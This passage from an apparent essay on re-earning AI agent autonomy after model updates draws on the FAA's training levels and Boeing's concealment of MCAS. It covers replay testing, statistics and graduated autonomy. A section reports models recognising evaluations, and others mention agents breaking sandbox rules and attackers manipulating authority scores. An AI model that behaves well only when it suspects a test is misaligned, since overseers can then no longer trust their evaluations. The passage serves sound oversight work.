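The manufacturer does most of the preparation. It identifies the differences, proposes the levels, tests and training, and supplies the aircraft or simulator and a safety pilot. The FAA can accept or change this plan. It also selects the test pilots, judges the results, invites comments from airlines and pilots' associations, and publishes a report with the minimum levels.

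An airline uses the report to write a training programme for the versions in its own fleet, and an FAA inspector must approve the programme. The report sets the minimum level of training, which the airline can exceed. The 2016 guidance included detailed instructions for airlines on tabulating the differences within their fleets, and for inspectors on reviewing the tables. The FAA left those instructions out of 120-53C, which it addresses mainly to manufacturers. Under the 2016 guidance, 60 days' notice was enough for the inspector to review most programmes, but a complicated one could take months.

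### How the levels worked for Boeing and Airbus

The FAA's *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-53A, Crew Qualification and Pilot Type Rating Requirements* (2007) reports several results from the system's first 16 years. The FAA placed the Boeing 767-400 at level D relative to the 767-200 and 767-300 because its flight deck had different visual displays and switch positions. Pilots of the older versions therefore had to practise on a device that simulates whole flying tasks, but they received credit for what the aircraft had in common. The hydraulic systems of the 757-200 and 767-200 differed only at level B because pilots could learn the difference from a computer course. The level depends on how much a change affects the pilot's work, which may have little to do with how much engineering the change required.

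The FAA found that the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 handled similarly, and allowed credit between them for recent experience, even though the A320 is a narrow-body aircraft with two engines and the A340 is a wide-body with four. Airline pilots must make a certain number of take-offs and landings within a set period to keep flying, and under this arrangement a landing in one of these aircraft can count towards the requirement for another. The credit applies only to recent experience, and pilots still have to learn each aircraft's own systems.

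Small differences can also add up over several versions. In the 2016 guidance's table for the Boeing 737 family, a pilot moving from the 737-200 to the 737-300 needed level C training. Moving from the 737-300 to the 737-700 also required level C, except that one display format required level D. Moving directly from the 737-200 to the 737-700 required level D throughout.

In 2007 the FAA said the safe operating history of the 757 and 767, whose pilots share a common rating, showed that it could continue to allow pilots credit between similar aircraft. It gave no accident rates, so this is the regulator's judgement of its own system, not a measured result. The FAA also said it wanted to reduce duplicate training and encourage manufacturers to make their aircraft more alike. Allowing credit rewards manufacturers for real similarity, but it also gives them a reason to play down differences.

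### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

The U.S. Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's training evaluators over the 737 MAX. Boeing admitted the facts in a 2021 agreement that deferred its prosecution.

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's new aircraft. Airlines that flew the previous version, the 737 Next Generation, would save a lot of money if their pilots could switch with level B training, which took a few hours on a computer or tablet. Level D training generally required a full flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and pilots had to travel to it when they might otherwise have been flying passengers. Boeing therefore made requiring no more than level B training a stated design objective. In December 2014, its chief technical pilot for the MAX wrote that if Boeing lost level B, he would be blamed for costing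 the company "tens of millions of dollars".

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which changed its aerodynamics. The nose tended to pitch up in sharp, high-speed turns, which pilots fly in certification tests but not in normal airline service. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

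In June 2015, Boeing told the FAA's training evaluators that MCAS could activate only during that kind of turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound). Boeing later extended the range to Mach 0.2 to 0.8, nearly all the speeds at which the MAX flew, including those around take-off and landing. It told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the extension, but not the training evaluators. In August 2016, the evaluators provisionally set level B without knowing that MCAS had changed.

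Three months later, the chief technical pilot encountered MCAS at low speed in a simulator. He told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither of them corrected the evaluators' mistake. The chief technical pilot then asked the evaluators twice to delete MCAS from their report, saying it operated outside normal flight, and they agreed. In July 2017 the FAA published the report, which set level B and did not mention MCAS, and the manuals and training materials for US airlines also left it out.

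On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157. After each crash, the FAA's training evaluators learned that MCAS had activated during the flight and may have played a role. The United States grounded the MAX on March 13.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion. It admitted the same facts again in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), after a finding that it had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The admissions concern what Boeing hid from the training evaluators. They do not establish that level D training would have prevented either crash or assess the engineering of MCAS.

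They do show that a careful grading procedure can produce the wrong answer if it relies on outdated information. The evaluators' provisional approval assumed that Boeing would make no significant changes to the aircraft's systems, as the chief technical pilot acknowledged in an email at the time. But the evaluators depended on Boeing to tell them about any such change, and the FAA colleagues who already knew about the change Boeing made worked in a separate group with its own reporting lines.

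### What the FAA changed afterwards

Under 120-53B, the FAA supplied the test pilots for every test except T6. Under the 2025 circular, the test pilots for airliners with 30 or more passenger seats, and for their cargo versions, must include pilots with varying levels of experience from US and foreign airlines that expect to fly the aircraft. Godlewski reports in *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* that the FAA had already used such pilots when it reapproved the 737 MAX. Expert test pilots may easily handle a difference that would confuse a newly qualified pilot, so a panel of only experts could set the level too low.

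The FAA also asks manufacturers for more information about automatic systems. For large transport aircraft, they should describe any system, such as MCAS, that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including what it does and how it can fail. Manufacturers should also explain how quickly they expect pilots to respond to certain malfunctions, and why.

The board must now also consider whether differences that are minor individually could together require more than level D training. It must choose a base aircraft that lets it assess all the changes made over the life of the design. Boeing had been producing versions of the 737 since the 1960s, and the FAA compared the MAX with the version immediately before it.

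The new circular is less strict in one respect. The older version required test pilots to fly T1 and T2 in the aircraft itself, except for some limited uses of simulators and cases the board could settle by analysis. The FAA now allows them to use a full flight simulator. That is reasonable if the simulator accurately reproduces the aircraft, and Boeing's own pilot discovered the extended range of MCAS in a simulator. But the FAA still relies heavily on manufacturers to list the differences. Although the reforms clarify what they should disclose, a manufacturer could still conceal something.

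### Why a new model is more like a new pilot

A type rating belongs to a pilot, who stays the same when the aircraft changes. The FAA can give credit for earlier training because the pilot's skills and habits carry over, and the main uncertainty is whether they suit the new equipment. When a deployer updates an agent's model, the update replaces the part that makes the decisions, while the equipment, including the tools and permissions, can stay the same. The closest equivalent at an airline is a new captain taking over the same aircraft. No airline would let that captain fly on the previous captain's type rating.

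On a strict reading, then, the comparison supports a full reset. But a new captain only has to complete a training course and pass a check, not repeat the previous captain's flights. This is partly because examiners know from long experience how people learn to fly and where they tend to go wrong, so good performance on a sample of manoeuvres is fairly strong evidence about the rest. A sample is weaker evidence for a new model, whose mistakes can be less predictable. For example, the newer models that Sheng and Lu tested failed some problems that their predecessors had solved.

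The FAA's levels also depend on training, which has no direct equivalent for a deployed agent. A pilot who struggles with a new display can practise until it becomes familiar, but most deployers cannot retrain the model they rent. They can add instructions to its prompt, much as an airline issues a bulletin, but then they need to test the new prompt too.

The comparison works better when the harness changes and the model stays the same. For example, when Google renamed the file tools in its Antigravity agent, an unchanged model would have been much like a pilot whose switches had been rearranged. A deployer could reasonably keep the evidence about the model's judgement and test whether it uses the renamed tools correctly.

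The pilot comparison also works well for the people who supervise an agent. They stay in their jobs while the agent changes, like pilots whose aircraft changes. A person who has reviewed refunds for six months knows which mistakes the old model tended to make, and after an update may look for those and miss the new ones. If the vendor or employer replaces the model without telling the reviewers, the reviewers are in a similar position to the 737 MAX pilots whose manuals did not mention MCAS.

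A deployer could therefore grade an update by what the agent's supervisors need to learn. If only the layout of the agent's reports has changed, a short note would be enough. If the new model makes different kinds of mistake, supervisors might need to practise on stored cases with those mistakes before they review live work. Training supervisors does not make the agent reliable, so the deployer also needs separate evidence that the new model can do the work, just as aviation decides whether an aircraft is airworthy separately from whether its pilots are qualified.

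### What deployers can borrow

A table of differences is useful for an agent, but harder to fill in than for an aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer chose most of the differences and can list them. A model vendor can list changes to settings, prices or the amount of text a model accepts, but it cannot list every way training changed the model's behaviour. The deployer has to find many of these changes by running both versions on the same cases. It can then grade each difference by its effect on the work, as the FAA did with the 767-400's switches and displays.

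The order of the FAA's tests also works well for testing an updated agent. T1 begins with a check in the familiar aircraft, and a deployer should likewise compare the old version with itself before comparing it with the new one. The deployer can set the pass criteria in advance and move to a more demanding test if the agent fails. If the deployer then revises the prompt and tries again, it should use new cases, just as the FAA repeats T3 with different pilots.

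Deployers can also decide in advance when a new version should stop getting credit for the old version's record. The FAA sets this limit at differences large enough to require level E training. A deployer might set it at any new failure involving an irreversible action, or at a certain rate of new failures in ordinary cases. Beyond that limit, the agent would have to earn its autonomy again for the affected work, but it could keep credit for unrelated tasks on which the new version has passed tests.

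The choice of base version matters for agents as much as for the 737. Suppose each new version fails on 5% of the cases the previous version handled correctly, and no later version fixes them. After four updates, the agent would handle only about 81% of the cases the original version handled correctly, even though each comparison with the previous version would show a loss of only 5%. The deployer should therefore compare each new version with the version on which the agent's record is based, using stored results if the vendor has retired that version.

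Aviation's pace of requalification would be too slow for AI agents. For the 737 MAX, 323 days passed between the provisional level B decision and the FAA's published report. A deployer that took as long over each version would fall more than five releases behind at the rate Anthropic released Opus models in 2026. But a deployer can test faster, because most of the FAA's tests need people to fly an aircraft or a simulator in real time, whereas a deployer can run many stored cases at once and have people review only the results that differ.

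## Testing only what changed in an updated agent

A deployer can treat an updated agent in a similar way, keeping the parts of its record that the update could not have affected and retesting the rest. This form of delta requalification has seven steps. The deployer lists what the update changed, marks which parts of the record depended on the changed components, and decides how deeply to test each class of task. It replays past cases on both versions, then runs the new version in shadow mode. The agent works at an interim level of autonomy until testing is complete. Finally, the deployer restores or withholds each level of autonomy the old version had.

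Deployers can skip the most tests when only the harness has changed. After a model swap, most of the saving comes from replaying stored cases quickly.

### How far existing proposals go

Feng and colleagues, who proposed certificates for an agent's level of autonomy, think any change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment can invalidate its certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, but renewal could be quicker for minor updates. Feng and colleagues don't define "minor", but their example of a change that matters is a new tool that can alter a database, because it creates new situations in which the agent may need approval.

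*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and other physical machines, recommends an impact analysis after every change that could affect safety. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, which check that the system can still do what it did before. Changes to the machine's body, its physical authority or its "core behavior" may require a new evaluation of the whole system. A new model arguably always changes core behaviour, so under a strict reading, targeted tests would not be enough after a model swap. The survey also warns against deploying an update merely because its average score is better.

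Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, propose keeping a collection of past incidents, simulated attacks and invented edge cases, and replaying it after every change to the model, the memory policy or the code around the tools. They would block any version that newly fails a top-priority case. Versions that pass would move on to simulations, then to shadow mode or a small share of live work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a similar suite of core workflows and past failures. Its tests compare outputs to find broken rules, such as a weakened refusal or a leak of sensitive data, and do not require identical wording.

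These are recommendations, not results from trials, and they make the strongest case for a short route when the update is small.

### Marking what the record depended on

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, gives explicit rules for deciding which evidence survives a change. Every test result goes into a register with a list of the components it depends on and a label for how strongly it depends on each. When a component changes, the deployer looks up the consequence:

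| Size of the change | Evidence that depends critically on the component | Evidence for which the component is relevant | Evidence for which it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | Keep | Keep |
| Minor | Retest | Review | Keep |
| Major | Discard | Retest | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for retesting can support the agent's existing authority until a set deadline, but it cannot justify giving the agent more. Discarded evidence can support neither. A result with no listed dependencies is marked for retesting after any change larger than a patch, so a deployer that keeps poor notes has to repeat more tests.

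The outcome depends heavily on how people assign the labels. In Srivastava's invented example of a refund agent, a major model update invalidates the evidence that a server-side check blocks refunds above the limit. That is odd, because the check is supposed to work whatever the model does. If the deployer had labelled the model as peripheral to the check, a review would have been enough. Srivastava presents the labels and the table as illustrations and has not tested whether they lead to better decisions.

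A model swap is a major change, and under these rules the deployer has to discard almost all evidence about the agent's judgement because that evidence depends critically on the model. Evidence about spending caps, permissions and sandboxes can still be used if the harness enforces them without relying on the model. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) takes this further for AI systems that carry out statistical analyses. A model swap requires no new evidence if the analysis is valid whichever permitted path the system takes. Few agents meet that condition for all their work, but many could for some of it. For example, a shop willing to refund any order under $10 on request does not need to retest the model's judgement on those refunds.

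### Choosing tests for each class of task

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent gets a new model. The deployer might plan its tests like this:

| Part of the record | What it depended on | Test | Autonomy until the agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above the cap never go through | A check in the harness | Force a few attempts and confirm that the check blocks them | Unchanged |
| Answers to policy questions | The model | Replay 300 stored questions | Acts alone; staff check one answer in ten |
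| Refunds under $50 | The model | Replay 1,000 stored cases, then use shadow mode | Acts after approval |
| Large refunds | The model, on few past cases | Replay every stored case | Acts after approval, even once it has passed |

The stored cases should come from two separate collections. The deployer can use a random sample of ordinary work to estimate how often the new version fails, and a collection of past incidents to check whether known problems have returned. The incidents cannot be used to estimate a failure rate because they are not a random sample.

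An agent that has handled 40 cases a day for 180 days has 7,200 cases in its log. The deployer can replay 2,995 of them as soon as the new model comes out. After a full reset, collecting that many from live work would take 75 days.

People must still judge the results, but they can skip most of them. Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that a case cannot show that one version is better than the other if both give the same answer, so reviewers need to look only at the disagreements. If the two versions take the same action in 95% of the 2,995 replayed cases, staff review about 150 cases, which takes about 12.5 hours at five minutes each. Reviewing all of them would take about 250 hours.

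In Balachandran's experiments, audits that needed human labels used a median of 327 labels with this method and 2,906 with uniform sampling. The language models were small, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the tasks were classification, where software can easily tell whether two answers match. The saving shrinks when answers are free text. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) ran an unchanged model twice on open-ended chat, altering only how the computer grouped the requests, and 11–21% of its responses changed in substance. For an agent, comparing actions, such as the amount refunded, is better than comparing the wording of messages.

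Reviewing only the cases where the two versions disagree also misses errors that both make, but the old version's record already gives an upper limit on how common those are. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the rate of new failures. A deployer can therefore add the upper limits on those two rates to get one for the new version, as long as the old limit still holds for the agent's current work.

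Some deployers will want another AI model to judge the disagreements. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's errors can depend on which version of the agent it is judging. If both versions fail in 10% of cases, but the judge catches 90% of the old version's failures and only 60% of the new version's, it will report a drop in the failure rate from 9% to 6% when the real rate has not changed. This could happen if the new version explains its mistakes more persuasively. Staff should check a random sample of the judge's verdicts on both versions.

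### A thousand replayed cases

Suppose the deployer replays 1,000 stored cases, of which the old version handled 900 correctly:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 891 | 9 |
| Old version wrong | 24 | 76 |

The new version fixes 24 errors and makes 9 new ones, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. If the deployer had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 cases, a gain of 1.5 percentage points could easily be luck, because the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points. Running both versions on the same cases removes most of that noise. With $g$ fixes and $b$ new failures in $N$ cases, the gain $D$ is $(g-b)/N$, as before, and its standard error is

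$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{g+b}{N} - D^2\right)}$$

Here the standard error is 0.57 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the gain gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 0.6 points, so the average improvement is probably real.

The exact McNemar test supports the same conclusion using only the 33 cases where the versions differ. If the update had made no difference on average, each of those cases would be as likely to be a new failure as a fix, and the chance of nine or fewer new failures would be 0.7%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version that tests for the opposite result, an excess of new failures. With it, they could detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3% in models compressed to make them cheaper to run.

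A deployer should not restore autonomy merely because such a test finds no significant decline, since a very small test will rarely find one. Non-inferiority testing, which is common in drug trials, puts the burden of proof on the new version. Before the test, the deployer sets a margin $\delta$, the largest loss it would accept. The new version passes only if

$$D - 1.645 \times SE > -\delta$$

In the example, the new version passes with any margin, even zero. But this test allows fixes to cancel out new failures, and a customer wrongly refused a refund gains nothing from the 24 cases that now go better. The deployer should therefore set a separate limit for new failures. The highest rate $p$ consistent with seeing only nine of them is the solution of

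$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{1000}{k} p^k (1-p)^{1000-k} = 0.05$$

which is about 1.6%. The new version would pass with a limit of 2% and fail with a limit of 1%, which allows at most four new failures in 1,000 cases. With only 50 cases and no new failures, the bound would be 5.8%, so the agent would fail on either limit for lack of evidence.

At this point the deployer has to read the nine cases.

| What the nine cases turn out to be | A reasonable decision |
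|---|---|
| Requests in a slightly wrong format, which the harness rejected before anything happened | Correct the prompt or the harness, then test on new cases |
| Small, unrelated errors that staff can reverse | Restore autonomy if a rate of up to 1.6% is acceptable for this work |
| Errors that all involve orders paid for with gift cards | Withhold autonomy for gift-card orders and collect more evidence on the rest |
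| Eight trivial errors and one deleted customer account | Require approval for deletions, whatever the other results |

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions, running each question 50 times on each model. On tests of following instructions, Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking tolerated small differences in format. The same update could therefore disrupt a harness that needs exact formatting and hardly affect a more tolerant one.

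If 60 of the 1,000 cases involved gift cards, the nine new failures give a rate of 15% for those cases. The other 940 cases had no new failures, which would exclude a rate above 0.32% if the deployer had chosen this grouping before seeing where the failures were. Almost any nine failures have something in common, so the deployer should define its task classes before the replay. Each class then needs enough cases of its own. Ten classes with 100 cases each and no new failures would exclude only rates above about 3% per class.

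Some of the nine failures may also be noise. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which one run per question missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had changed and flagged 25% of those whose rate had not. The repeat runs have to cover every case on both versions. If only the nine failures were rerun and any that passed were forgiven, a case that the new version fails half the time could be forgiven even though the new version has become less reliable on it. Running 1,000 cases five times on each version makes 10,000 runs, so this is practical only if software can score most of them.

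### From shadow mode to restored autonomy

Stored cases gradually stop resembling current work as prices, policies and customers' requests change. Shadow mode tests the new version on current cases. It also lets the deployer check the replay, since a much higher rate of new failures in shadow mode than in the replay suggests that the stored sample was out of date or unrepresentative.

If the vendor has already retired the old version, the deployer needs an interim level of autonomy for the new one during these tests. Srivastava's rule for evidence awaiting a retest is a sensible starting point, because it lets the agent keep some of its authority until a deadline but grants no additional authority. After a model swap, the deployer could apply that rule to tasks where mistakes are minor and reversible, and require approval again for the others. Without a deadline, an interim level can easily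 become permanent.

In *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises customers to start a new version on 5–10% of live traffic. They should also be able to return to a known good version within five minutes, and rehearse the switch every quarter. These steps limit the damage from a bad update, but such a small share of traffic produces little evidence when volume is low. If an agent handles 40 cases a day, the new version would receive only two to four of them, so 299 clean cases would take at least 75 days.

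The deployer can restore autonomy one task class at a time as each passes. At the shop, staff might cut back their checks on policy answers after a week, while small refunds still need approval for another month. If a class fails, the deployer can revise the prompt and retest on new cases, or fully reset that class and leave the others alone.

### A new model comes without a list of changes

The most obvious objection is that nobody can carry out the first step for a model swap, because no vendor can list everything that training changed. Software doesn't make up for this. Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably identified new failures across different models and tasks, even when the signal compared the old and new versions directly.

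An update aimed at one subject also changes many decisions on other subjects. Usama and Qadir trained models on a declared area, such as medicine or a particular policy, and then counted how many decisions changed inside and outside it. Only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared area. One medical update raised overall accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the decisions on those subjects switched between right and wrong. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, and the models had up to 72 billion parameters. A vendor's new flagship model usually involves much broader retraining, so its release notes are probably an even worse guide to which decisions changed.

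The developer can reduce how much an update changes decisions outside its declared area. When Usama and Qadir also trained the updated model to reproduce the old one's decisions on unrelated prompts, these changes fell three- to sevenfold for several kinds of update. A few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled cases were then enough to show that no more than 5% of decisions outside the area had changed. Most deployers cannot do this training themselves because they rent the model, but a vendor could offer it for small updates.

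For an ordinary model swap, a deployer should assume that any of the model's judgements may have changed, and replay a random sample from every task class that relies on them. Replaying only the cases that seem related to the announced improvements would miss most of the changes in an update like those Usama and Qadir measured.

### The new version may take another path

A single question is simple to replay, but a long task is harder. If the old version looked up an order by email address and the new one asks the customer for the order number, the log won't contain the customer's answer.

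Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged runs of an agent that worked in a computer sandbox. The new model reproduced none of the runs in full, while the original model reproduced all of them under the same settings. The old log therefore could not show how any of the 99 tasks would have ended with the new model, so each task needed a fresh run from the start.

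The results were much better when only the harness changed. The researchers added a gate that refused any action a monitoring model scored as too risky, after which the agent could try something else. The old harness had never refused an action, so the log of 7,200 runs had no record of what the agent would do after a refusal. To find out, they restored saved copies of the sandbox and reran only the tasks that the gate would have interrupted, 14% of the total at one setting and 41% at another. They predicted that the agent would break the sandbox's rules in 27.9% and 15.8% of runs, respectively, and the rates in live runs were 28.8% and 16.5%. With the log already available, the reruns took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to support the same decisions. The agents used mid-sized open models from one family, so the accuracy may differ with other agents.

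*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool for testing changes of this kind. It records every call to a model or tool, then reruns chosen calls with new code and returns stored results for the rest. In one of its six test incidents, an agent treated a request to sell about $1,000 of stock as a request to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The tool replays the model's stored request and checks whether the corrected trading code blocks it. All six tests worked as intended, but the model responses were simulated, and the researchers wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together.

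The method works less well for a new model, whose calls have to run live. Chronicle raises an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls than before. But it matches stored results by name and order, so a new model that looked up a different customer could receive the old customer's data.

For long tasks, the deployer should restore the original starting conditions, which it must save when the case first happens, let each version work in its own copy, and compare where they finish. Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested an agent that took over a task from another agent. It broke the rules in 11.5% of runs when it took over live, but in 17.8% when it started in a clean workspace. Starting it from a saved copy of the handover gave a result close to the live rate, about 11.8%.

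Testing an updated agent in conversation also requires someone to answer its new questions. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) compared agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 by giving them the same simulated persona, subject and random seed. Opus 4.8 had the higher median score in all four settings with more than one matched pair, but it scored lower in at least one pair. Simulated customers may be more patient or more predictable than real ones, so for the parts of a task that depend on people's reactions, the deployer still needs to run the agent in shadow mode and then closely review its live work.

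### The model may recognise the test

Retesting relies on the agent behaving the same way in a test as it does at work. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour, and alignment tests often involve contrived temptations that a stored refund case does not. Still, a deployer can't assume that good behaviour in a test will continue afterwards.

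Paired comparison does not solve this. If the new version recognises tests more often than the old one, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.2 relative to its other recent models, the comparison will favour the new version even if its ordinary work is no better. The effect might cancel out if both versions behaved equally well when they suspected a test.

Small cues can also change an agent's behavior. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues announced their gate in the agent's prompt, more runs aborted than expected from the logs of runs without the announcement. A deployer can check for this effect by running the same cases with and without a cue, such as a sentence mentioning a review. If the results differ, the deployer should give little weight to tests that contain the cue.

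Stored cases from real work are a good choice for this reason, as long as the deployer removes signs of their age, such as old dates and customer records that no longer match. Shadow mode is more realistic because the cases are live, although the agent may notice that its actions have no effect. Neither method can rule out a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. The deployer therefore needs limits in the harness to prevent the worst outcomes, and must keep checking some of the agent's work after it regains its autonomy.

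### Small changes can add up

A non-inferiority margin allows a small drop in performance at each update, and these drops add up. With a margin of one percentage point and six new models in a year, every model could pass the test and the agent could still end up almost six points worse than the version that earned its autonomy. Drug regulators face the same problem, called bio-creep, when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the one before.

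Wrong verdicts accumulate as well. If six updates in a row are just bad enough that they should fail, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 26%. Balachandran proposes sharing one allowance for error among all the updates. Dividing 5% equally among six leaves about 0.8% for each, which raises the number of clean cases needed to rule out a 0.1% failure rate from 2,995 to 4,786. This controls wrong verdicts, but the deployer also has to limit the losses it knowingly accepts.

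Changes from successive updates partly cancel out. On the hard mathematics problems in Xu and Wu's study, the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by 7.3 points, and the move to Sol lowered it by 4.1. The second update made 15% of the problems reliably worse, but only 5% were worse under Sol than under GPT-5.4. Much of what the second update made worse was therefore something the first had improved. A deployer that compared Sol only with GPT-5.5 would have been too pessimistic about how well a record built on GPT-5.4 still applied. On the instruction-following tests, a deployer that looked only at the first update would have seen a gain of 1.9 points, but the two updates together produced a loss of 2.0.

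Comparing each new version with both its predecessor and the version that earned the record would reveal either pattern. Srivastava's register does not model how patches build up, and Srivastava advises organisations to limit cumulative change. For example, a deployer could allow a total loss of two percentage points and 20 altered prompts or tools since the last full reset. Once the agent reaches either limit, the next update, however small, triggers another full reset.

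## Adjusting an agent's autonomy continuously

Continuous recertification raises or lowers an agent's authority as evidence arrives, whether or not the model has changed. A full reset and delta requalification, by contrast, each end with a decision that stands until the next update.

Continuous adjustment suits frequent updates in one respect, because the deployer can treat a new model as another event that may change the evidence. But evidence about the new model takes as long to collect as before. Until the deployer has it, they still have to choose how much the updated agent may do.

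### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, works out the idea in unusual detail. Shajari is an independent researcher in Canada who has applied for patents on related methods. The scheme separates two properties of evidence. A test result is valid if it is genuine and has not expired. It is applicable if the agent and its surroundings still meet the conditions under which the test took place. Only evidence with both properties counts:

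$$E_t^* = \{e \in E_t \mid \text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e,X_t)\}$$

Here $E_t$ is all the evidence on file at time $t$, and $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its environment. After a model swap, an evaluation of the old model remains valid as a record of what that model did, but it doesn't apply to the new model.

Suppose a trading agent may place live orders because the deployer accepts the claim that its model is reliable, and the claim depends on an evaluation of that model. The deployer records these links in a dependency graph, which runs from the model to the evaluation, the claim and finally the permission. When the deployer replaces the model, software follows the links and finds that the evaluation no longer applies. Unless other evidence supports the claim, the software withdraws the claim and looks up what the deployer's policy allows without it. The agent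 might still be allowed to analyse shares and make recommendations, but not to trade.

Changes outside the agent can also reduce its authority. If testers evaluated the agent only in calm markets, the evaluation doesn't apply during a crash, so the agent's authority shrinks, then recovers when the market calms down. Its authority can never exceed a ceiling that the deployer sets separately, however good the evidence becomes.

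Actions already in progress need separate treatment. An agent might get approval for an order, put it in a queue, and lose some of its authority before the order goes out. Shajari numbers each state of the agent's authority and stamps each approval with the current number. If an order was approved under number 41 and the current number is 42, the gateway refuses it, and the agent has to ask again. A deployer that swaps models while work is in progress needs a similar check under any of the three approaches.

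For a model swap, though, the scheme leads to much the same result as delta requalification. Evidence about the old model's judgement stops applying, and the agent loses the authority based on that evidence until someone tests the new model. The graph quickly shows which authority to withdraw, but a deployer still needs 2,995 clean cases to rule out a 0.1% failure rate.

### A test in simulated trading

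Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker and ran six scenarios.

| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tried a kind of trade that nobody had authorised | The software refused it before it reached the broker |
| A less thoroughly tested model replaced the old one | The agent's authority shrank |
| The market entered conditions outside the evaluation, then returned to normal | The agent went from placing live orders of up to $10,000 to proposing simulated ones of up to $1,000, then recovered |
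| Two deployers with different policies saw the same loss of evidence | The cautious one stopped live trading, and the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000 |
| Someone changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing changed |
| The agent used an approval from before its authority shrank | The software refused it, and the broker received nothing |

These tests show that the software follows its own rules. Shajari designed the scheme, the program and the scenarios, and fed each change directly into the software, so the results don't show how often or how quickly a real deployment would notice a change. They also depend on the graph being correct. If the deployer forgets to link a piece of evidence to the model, a model swap leaves the agent's authority unchanged. Shajari reports that authority fell in the model-swap scenario, the most relevant one here, but gives no figures.

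The agent regained authority it had lost, but no scenario tested whether it could earn more than it started with. Shajari has not compared the scheme with a simpler one, such as a hand-written list of which changes cancel which permissions. The scheme also doesn't measure whether an agent behaves in tests as it does at work, so valid and applicable evidence could still mislead the deployer.

Automatic reductions in autonomy also create a new risk. An attacker who can make an agent look unreliable, for example by sending it strange requests, could repeatedly strip it of authority and cancel its pending work. Shajari suggests asking for corroboration when the evidence is ambiguous and acting at once on clear signs of tampering.

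### Staged rollouts, demotion and rollback

Software companies already use simpler versions of these ideas. In a staged rollout, or canary release, a company gives a new version to a small, random share of users and keeps the old version for a comparison group. If the new version does worse, the company stops the release and returns everyone to the old one. Without random assignment, the new version might get easier cases and look better than it is.

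AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* applies similar methods to agents. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, with weights for accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. The score determines the agent's tier:

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
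| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Agents move down tiers faster than they move up. To move up, an agent must score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window of 50 actions. This margin stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth. An agent moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a floor or the software detects an attempt to manipulate it. If staff reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score can't exceed 70. The software also inserts a few artificial cases with known answers and checks which tools the agent uses on them.

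AWS reports no results from using the pattern, and 50 actions is a small sample. An agent that fails 5% of the time has an 8% chance of completing 50 actions without a failure, and one that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance. A score based on so few actions can reveal a collapse in quality, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent deserves full autonomy.

The window also causes trouble at an update. Any change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers a new round of tests, in which a single unauthorised tool call blocks the release. But no rule returns the updated agent to the lowest tier or clears its score. After the new version's first 25 actions, half of the window still describes the old version. A deployer using this pattern should start a new window for each model version. It should also treat the model's name as part of the configuration, so that a swap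 triggers the tests. (Sato's Progressive Trust draft has the same gap.)

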